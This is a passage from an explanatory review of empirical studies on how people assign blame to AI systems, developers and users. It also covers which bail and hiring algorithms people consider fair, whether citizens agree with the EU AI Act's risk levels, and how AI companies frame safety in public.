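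People's blame of the machine depended much more on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. Participants explained their ratings in their own words, and the researchers sorted 993 of these answers. People who stressed the machine's role, or said outright that it was to blame, rated its blame about 1.8 points higher than others did. People who rejected the idea of blaming software rated it about 1.4 points lower, and those who pointed to its programming about 1 point lower. Including these reasons in a statistical model raised the share of variation it explained in blame of the machine from 3% to 44%.

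If this is right, people ask whether a machine is the kind of thing one can blame, which they rarely need to ask about adults. Only those who think it is blame the machine about as much as they blame its developer and user. This account would also explain why discrimination, which matters so much when people judge each other, made so little difference when they judged the machine.

The evidence for this account is weaker than the 44% makes it look. Participants wrote their explanations to justify ratings they had just given, and "the system is to blame" nearly restates a high rating. In the third experiment, the researchers tried to change people's beliefs directly by telling some of them that the AI had learned without explicit rules from its developer. This barely affected how autonomous people thought the AI was, so the experiment could not show whether changing such beliefs would change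 blame.

Two other results support the earlier surveys. Participants again gave the machine less responsibility for making sure that decisions were correct. In the second experiment, for example, it scored 3.26, compared with 4.40 for the developer and 4.71 for the user. Participants who stressed the machine's role also blamed its developer slightly more than other participants did.

### Whether explanations shield developers

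These experiments also tested part of an argument that Lima had made a year earlier. Many supporters of explainable AI hope that it will help people trace responsibility back to humans. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argued that it could do the opposite. They were concerned with explanations that a system adds after making a decision, rather than with models simple enough for people to follow directly. The argument has three steps:

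1. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon treats blame as a response to the reasons behind someone's conduct. If a system appears to give reasons for its decisions, people may see it as an agent that acts on reasons, and therefore as something to blame.
2. Explanations can make the people subject to a decision look responsible too. If a system tells a rejected applicant what would have secured a loan, it may seem that the applicant controlled the outcome, even if they could not have met the condition.
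3. Designers choose which explanations a system gives. They can use them to emphasise the role of the machine or the applicant and obscure their own.

Lima and his co-authors recommended using models that people can understand directly, testing explanations on the people who will receive them, and replacing self-regulation with binding regulation. They accepted that designers do not always deserve all the blame.

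The 2023 results count against the first step. People did not blame a system more, or its developer less, when the system gave an ordinary reason than when it gave none. The results also count against the hope that explanations help people hold humans responsible. However, the explanations were short, simple statements, and a system that defended its decision in conversation might seem more like an agent.

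The researchers did not test the second step, because they never asked how much blame Taylor deserved. A narrower version of the third step still holds. People blamed developers more when a system gave a discriminatory reason, so a developer whose system discriminates has an incentive to make it give a harmless-sounding one. But giving no explanation would protect the developer about as well. The problem is that developers can conceal discrimination, and a rule that only requires some explanation would not prevent this. Lima and colleagues wrote in 2023 that developers who want to shift blame may have to do so more deliberately, since merely providing an explanation has no effect.

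People may still want explanations for other reasons. In the bail surveys, the statement about the AI that participants agreed with most strongly was that it should justify its advice or decision.

### Damages and verdicts

For *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (2023), Lima, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues asked 572 people how much users and developers should pay in legal damages in 37 scenarios from the book *How Humans Judge Machines*. People expected both to pay, but developers to pay more. The amounts varied substantially between scenarios, and depended partly on how morally wrong the act seemed and whether it had victims. The survey covered only payments by users and developers, which avoided the problem that machines own nothing. It also did not show what happens to the blame that people would otherwise put on the machine.

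Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US participants to act as jurors in two of four cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. After some training in the legal tests for negligence, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

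Of the 190 mock jurors who passed the checks on both cases, 36% assigned the AI some fault in at least one. This supports Lima's finding that people blame machines, but most of the jurors assigned the AI no fault in either case. One likely reason is that they had to divide a fixed total, while Lima's respondents rated each party separately and could blame a machine without blaming anyone else less. The jurors had also just learned a legal definition of fault. Their tendency to fault the AI was at most weakly related to how much of a mind they saw in the AI systems they used. Similarly, Lima's respondents had wanted to punish machines that they considered barely aware of anything.

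Suppose a juror first assigns 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the deployer took over the AI's share in the second division, it would end up with 55%. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had faulted the AI (73%), at least part of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead.

Much of this may be arithmetic, because a juror who raises everyone's share in proportion also gives the victim and the user more. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). Some of these shifts may reflect people changing their minds, since no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list.

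In 2023 Lima and his colleagues found no sign that blaming a machine lets its developer escape blame. The mock jurors' answers suggest that blaming the machine could help the company that deploys it, once the law requires someone else to take the machine's share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, which resembles Lima's 2021 suggestion. Victims could then collect from the deployer what the user cannot afford to pay. This would not help victims who take the AI's share themselves, because their own fault reduces their compensation.

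Real verdicts cannot show directly whether jurors blame AI, because jurors cannot assign fault to the AI system. The mock jurors' task was closer to a trial than that of Lima's respondents. In the last stage, they saw how their percentages of fault would translate into payments. Some learned a rule with a threshold, such as one that denies all compensation to a victim who is at least 50% at fault. Only 10 of their 258 judgments (3.9%) then crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had learned rules without thresholds. This suggests that a rule's financial consequences seldom change people's findings of fault by enough to matter.

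They still decided alone after reading a short description, whereas actual jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. Small changes to a case can also reverse whether people blame the human or the machine more. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed an automated car less than a human driver when both had made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. Lima's surveys are therefore a better guide to which parties people will want to hold responsible than to the percentages or sums a court would award.

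## Algorithmic discrimination, the EU AI Act and how companies define AI safety

Besides studying how people assign blame after an AI system causes harm, Lima has studied what they want before harm occurs, including which algorithms they consider fair and which AI systems they think governments should restrict.

### Which facts a bail algorithm may use

People disagree about which data an algorithm may fairly use to score defendants. Governments and companies that set up boards to oversee such algorithms therefore need to know whose opinions are likely to differ. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2022), which Lima co-wrote, covers both demographics and personal experience.

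In December 2021 they surveyed US residents and kept 329 responses. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how fair it would be for a bail algorithm like COMPAS to use each of eight facts about a defendant. The average rating was 4.06. Respondents considered the current charge and the adult criminal record largely fair to use, juvenile offences less fair, and age, gender and race unfair.

Political leaning was the only characteristic that predicted ratings across all eight facts. On a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, each step toward conservative was associated with a rating 0.24 points higher, or about one point between the extremes. Liberals and conservatives still ranked the facts in almost the same order.

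The 15% of respondents who had attended a bail hearing, about 48 people, thought it less fair than other respondents did to use juvenile felonies (by 0.82 points) and juvenile misdemeanours (by 0.70). Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that oversight boards should include people with different political views and people who have experienced the decisions in question.

The evidence on politics is stronger than the evidence on bail hearings. The researchers compared ten characteristics with eight facts, and about four of these 80 comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The results for bail hearings passed a stricter threshold, but they concern two closely related facts and a small group. There are still good reasons to put former defendants on a board, because they know things about bail that other members do not.

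### Fair, affirmative and discriminatory algorithms

Much of the work on algorithmic fairness involves making algorithms meet a mathematical standard of equal treatment. Critics argue that this does nothing about systemic injustice, the disadvantages that institutions keep imposing on certain groups. Some of them propose "affirmative" algorithms, which deliberately favour people from marginalised groups. For example, a tool that predicts crime could lower the risk scores of people from groups that the police have historically targeted too heavily.

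Lima, Grgić-Hlača, Zou and Markus Langer of the University of Freiburg wrote two papers on algorithmic discrimination in 2025. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, which they presented at CHI, is about how laypeople see discriminatory algorithms against a background of systemic injustice. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, a preprint from May, also covers attitudes towards algorithms that favour marginalised people.

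The preprint reports two experiments with US residents. In one, 598 people read about an algorithm that helps companies choose whom to interview for a job. In the other, 595 people read about one that helps courts decide on bail. Each participant saw one of four versions:

- A fair algorithm was equally likely to recommend similar people from any group.
- An affirmative one favoured groups that had historically faced discrimination.
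- A discriminatory one favoured groups that had historically received better treatment.
- A control version gave no information about groups.

The descriptions did not name any groups or use the words "affirmative" or "discriminatory". Participants rated the algorithm's fairness and objectivity, their trust in it and their support for its use.

| | Hiring | Bail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fair algorithm | Rated above the affirmative and discriminatory ones on every measure | Same |
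| Affirmative algorithm | Rated above the discriminatory one | Rated about as low as the discriminatory one |
| Who favoured the affirmative algorithm more | Liberals, in trust and support | Non-white participants, on every measure |

Opinions of the fair algorithm did not depend on politics, race or gender. Liberals rated the affirmative algorithm about as highly as the fair one in hiring, while conservatives rated it about as low as the discriminatory one.

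Lima and colleagues trace this disagreement to different beliefs about who is marginalised. When they asked participants to name marginalised groups, 82% mentioned racial minorities, but only 23% mentioned women (or, occasionally, men) and 16% mentioned people on low incomes. Liberals named several of these groups more often than conservatives. In the bail experiment, white participants were less likely to name racial minorities.

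This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it. Beliefs and attitudes both varied with politics and race, which could happen without one causing the other. Some participants also read two paragraphs explaining that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust to certain groups, and this had no significant effect on their opinions of any algorithm. Two paragraphs may be too few to change such a belief, or people may accept that a group has suffered injustice and still think an algorithm should ignore group membership.

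### What the AI Act requires

The European Union adopted the AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, in June 2024. It regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose to health, safety, fundamental rights and values such as democracy. In *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, Lima, Gasiola and colleagues (2026) divide the Act's rules for AI systems into three levels.

| Risk level | Legal consequence | Examples |
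| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Ban | Inferring students' emotions in class; using social media profiles to decide who receives financial assistance |
| High | Mandatory requirements, such as human oversight | Grading exams; deciding which employees to promote |
| Minimal | Voluntary standards | Summarising books; recommending films |

A system is high-risk if its use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, or if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs independent safety checks under other EU laws. A company can take a listed system out of the high-risk category by judging that it poses no significant risk. The Act has no equivalent rule for moving an unlisted system into the category if it turns out to be dangerous.

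Some duties apply regardless of risk level. For example, providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system when this is not obvious. General-purpose AI models have separate rules, which the study does not cover.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, to simplify how the Act is put into practice while keeping its risk-based approach. The Commission and European standards bodies have to turn the Act's broad requirements into detailed guidelines and technical standards, and Lima and colleagues hoped to inform this work.

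They had some reason to suspect that the public disagreed with the approach. In a 2020 consultation, 55% of business responses supported limiting mandatory requirements to high-risk systems, compared with 39% of citizen responses. However, only 406 citizens took part, and the questions presented the Commission's approach as the only option.

### From a ban in law to the public's answers

To build their list, two of the researchers drafted 158 possible uses of AI. Two colleagues with legal training classified each one under the Act and removed those whose risk level was unclear. After further editing, 48 systems remained, of which 10 were banned, 26 high-risk and 12 minimal-risk. Article 5 bans the system that infers students' emotions, while inferring the emotions of people in a shopping mall is only high-risk.

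The survey company Qualtrics recruited participants in Germany, France, Spain and the United States. The paper's abstract gives their number as 1,421, but its methods section reports 1,413 analysed responses. The smaller number fits the main analyses, which use 5,652 judgments, four for each of 1,413 people.

Participants read the Act's definitions of "AI system" and "risk" and had to pass a short test on them. They then saw four of the 48 systems, chosen at random. Those who saw the classroom system learned only that it was "intended to be used to infer students' emotions during class". Participants rated the risk each system posed to ten rights and three values (democracy, the rule of law and the environment) from 0 (no risk) to 6 (extreme risk), and chose whether it should be banned, regulated in some way or not regulated.

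Lima and colleagues reasoned that if the public agreed with the Act, banned systems would score around 6, high-risk ones between 3 and 5, and minimal-risk ones between 0 and 2. The average risk across all 48 systems ranged only from 2.57 for the environment to 3.76 for the protection of personal data. The largest gap between legal levels was 0.67 points, between minimal-risk and banned systems on the right to liberty. For ten of the 13 rights and values, ratings of banned and high-risk systems did not differ significantly.

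The benchmark for banned systems is too demanding, because a system can deserve a ban for endangering just one or two rights. Inferring students' emotions may threaten their privacy, but it hardly threatens the environment, so even a lawyer who fully supported the ban would not give it 6 on every item. The small gaps between levels are better evidence of a mismatch than the lack of very high scores.

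The choices about regulation were similar across levels too. The paper's regression estimates imply roughly these percentages:

| Legal level | No regulation | Regulation | Ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal risk | 11% | 81% | 9% |
| High risk | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Unacceptable risk | 5% | 77% | 18% |

Support for a ban was about twice as high for systems that the Act prohibits as for minimal-risk ones, but it was still low. Most people preferred regulation for all ten prohibited systems, including the classroom system. Even when about one in four people wanted a ban, as with a system that alters a face in a political advertisement to influence voters, most of the rest chose regulation.

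For the last system they saw, participants also rated the importance of ten of the Act's requirements, again from 0 to 6. The average ratings ranged from 4.05 for human oversight to 4.58 for accuracy, robustness and safety. Ratings differed little between the Act's risk levels, although the Act makes most of these requirements mandatory only for high-risk systems.

Americans and Spaniards perceived similar levels of risk, but Americans were 11 percentage points more likely to want a ban. Lima and colleagues reported no substantial differences between countries, yet this gap is larger than the one between minimal-risk and banned systems. Nationality may not be the reason for it, since the Spanish participants were on average 12 years younger than the Americans and almost twice as many of them had a background in computing.

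The paper won a CNIL/EHESS Award in 2026, named after the French data protection authority and a social science university in Paris.

### Do people want one set of rules for all AI?

Lima and colleagues suggest that the public may want minimum standards for every AI system. They compare this with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which applies to all processing of personal data but sets an organisation's obligations according to the risk. At CHI they presented their findings as a contrast between the Act's risk "pyramid" and a public that expects mandatory requirements for everything.

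The answers show that people want some regulation of nearly everything, but not that they want the same regulation for everything. The option "regulated in some way" covers both a short notice to users and rules so strict that few companies could meet them. Someone who wanted light rules for film recommendations and very strict ones for emotion recognition would have chosen it both times.

The option also matches current law better than Lima and colleagues suggest. They treat it as equivalent to the Act's high-risk level. But an AI system that makes small talk, which they class as minimal-risk, may have to disclose that it is AI, and one that recommends music based on people's preferences must usually comply with the GDPR. A participant who wanted such systems "regulated in some way" may have wanted only what the law already requires.

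People may also have struggled to tell the risks apart, as the researchers acknowledge. The environment had the lowest average of all 13 items, at 2.57, so the average risk to a fair trial was at least that high. Given the gaps between risk levels, even the minimal-risk systems must have scored about 2.2 or more for risk to a fair trial. These systems do things such as summarise books, recommend films and draft emails, and it is hard to see how most of them could affect anyone's trial. Some participants were probably expressing a general unease about AI, which is common. Fortune (2026) reports a Pew survey from the same year in which most Americans said that AI was advancing too fast.

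*Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification* (2024), a survey of Germans about systems that recognise people from a distance, found that public opinion did not reflect the Act's fine distinctions between permitted and prohibited uses. People who thought the technology discriminatory were more likely to want a ban. Similarly, in Lima's study, perceived risk to equal treatment predicted support for a ban more strongly than any other perceived risk, although each extra point of perceived risk added only about two percentage points to that support.

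The short descriptions probably contributed as well. The Act bans some systems because they exploit vulnerable people in ways that cause significant harm. The researchers left out the harm because mentioning it might have pushed people towards a ban. As a result, participants judged a system that infers people's income to target political advertisements without reading about the harm that would make it illegal. This is less of a problem for the classroom system, whose description already includes what makes it objectionable. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) recommends asking about specific concerns, such as errors that lead to wrongful convictions, and about the trade-offs people would accept, which would give participants more detail on which to base their answers.

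Finally, respondents may have chosen regulation because it was the middle of three options, and people who are unsure often choose a moderate answer. The survey also did not mention that rules might make a service more expensive or delay it, so respondents had no downside to weigh. Future researchers could separate these explanations by replacing the middle option with several specific rules and describing the added expense or delay each would cause.

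A survey that did force a choice also found strong support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety before innovation than one that put innovation before safety. This preference was about equally strong for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Respondents rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the midpoint of the scale.

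These results make it unlikely that the support for regulation in Lima's study comes only from the middle option. They don't show whether people would prefer one set of rules to three levels, because the proposals didn't differ in this respect.

Lundgren and Tallberg's findings also count against another of Lima's suggestions. He and his co-authors took the similar answers from four countries as initial support for international minimum standards, but people in different countries can want similar protections without wanting to share a regulator. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked about international regulation directly, people in Germany preferred it to national regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and people in China preferred national rules.

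The study is good evidence that Europeans and Americans would accept more regulation of everyday AI than the Act imposes. It is weaker evidence against having risk levels, and it gives legislators little reason to lift the ban on inferring students' emotions. Most participants did not ask for that ban, but they had only a one-line description and heard no arguments for it.

### How companies talk about safety

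The companies that broader rules would cover have asked for narrower regulation. Anthropic, for example, has written that regulation should be "as surgical as possible". *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines this and other statements to study how three leading AI companies present safety to the public. Ankolika De, a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University, led the work while visiting the institute in Bochum. The paper returns to the corporate influence that Lima and Cha warned about in 2020.

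The researchers searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "accountability". They took the top 25 results for each company and finished collecting the documents in July 2025. The 75 documents were 38 updates on policies and similar matters, 28 opinion or perspective pieces, and 9 help or research pages.

They used critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how language creates and justifies power. De and Lima developed a set of labels for the documents' content and tested it on samples. De then applied the labels to the whole collection, and the three authors together interpreted the patterns, including what the documents left out.

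They found that the companies describe safety as a responsibility shared with users, governments and civil society, but rarely specify who will be accountable for actual harm. Google, for instance, advised governments to be cautious about new liability rules because the wrong ones "might place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety".

The companies also present themselves as the natural authorities on safety by pointing to their expertise, internal committees and stated missions. They describe safety as a never-ending process, because nobody can foresee every use of a system before its release. They also compare AI with nuclear power and aviation. De and her co-authors think that these comparisons lend the companies authority. They could also work against the companies, because outside regulators can shut down a reactor or ground an aircraft.

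De and colleagues argue that this language makes companies look responsible and open to participation while limiting outside control. They want researchers in their field to stop adopting it uncritically, and they want conferences to examine their sponsorship policies. They also propose teaching the public to read such documents critically, for example by asking who is accountable for a given harm.

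A company could reply that the method makes a favourable reading almost impossible. The researchers can read a call for regulation as an attempt to shape the rules, and the absence of one as resistance to oversight. They can read an admission that testing cannot reveal every danger as an excuse prepared in advance, although the admission is true and users ought to know it. The authors do not say what a company could have written that would count against their argument. They do acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and do not generalise, and that public documents cannot show what companies do internally.

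*Brainrot* (2026), a separate analysis of what the industry and technical researchers treat as AI safety, found that discrimination and hate speech had always been among the main concerns in developing generative AI. Companies could also cite this finding to dispute the suggestion that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms people already suffer. It would give them only limited support, because the analysis measured which concerns received attention, not whether anyone had dealt with them.

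Sharing responsibility is not necessarily evasive either, and Lima himself has suggested joint and several liability for harm that AI causes. But under that rule it is clear whom a victim can pursue, whereas the company documents mostly don't specify who would pay. The researchers did look for the subject, since their search included "accountability", but contracts and terms of service may cover it in more detail than blog posts do. Their critique is most convincing on this subject, and a company could answer it by stating which harms it will compensate and who can enforce that promise.
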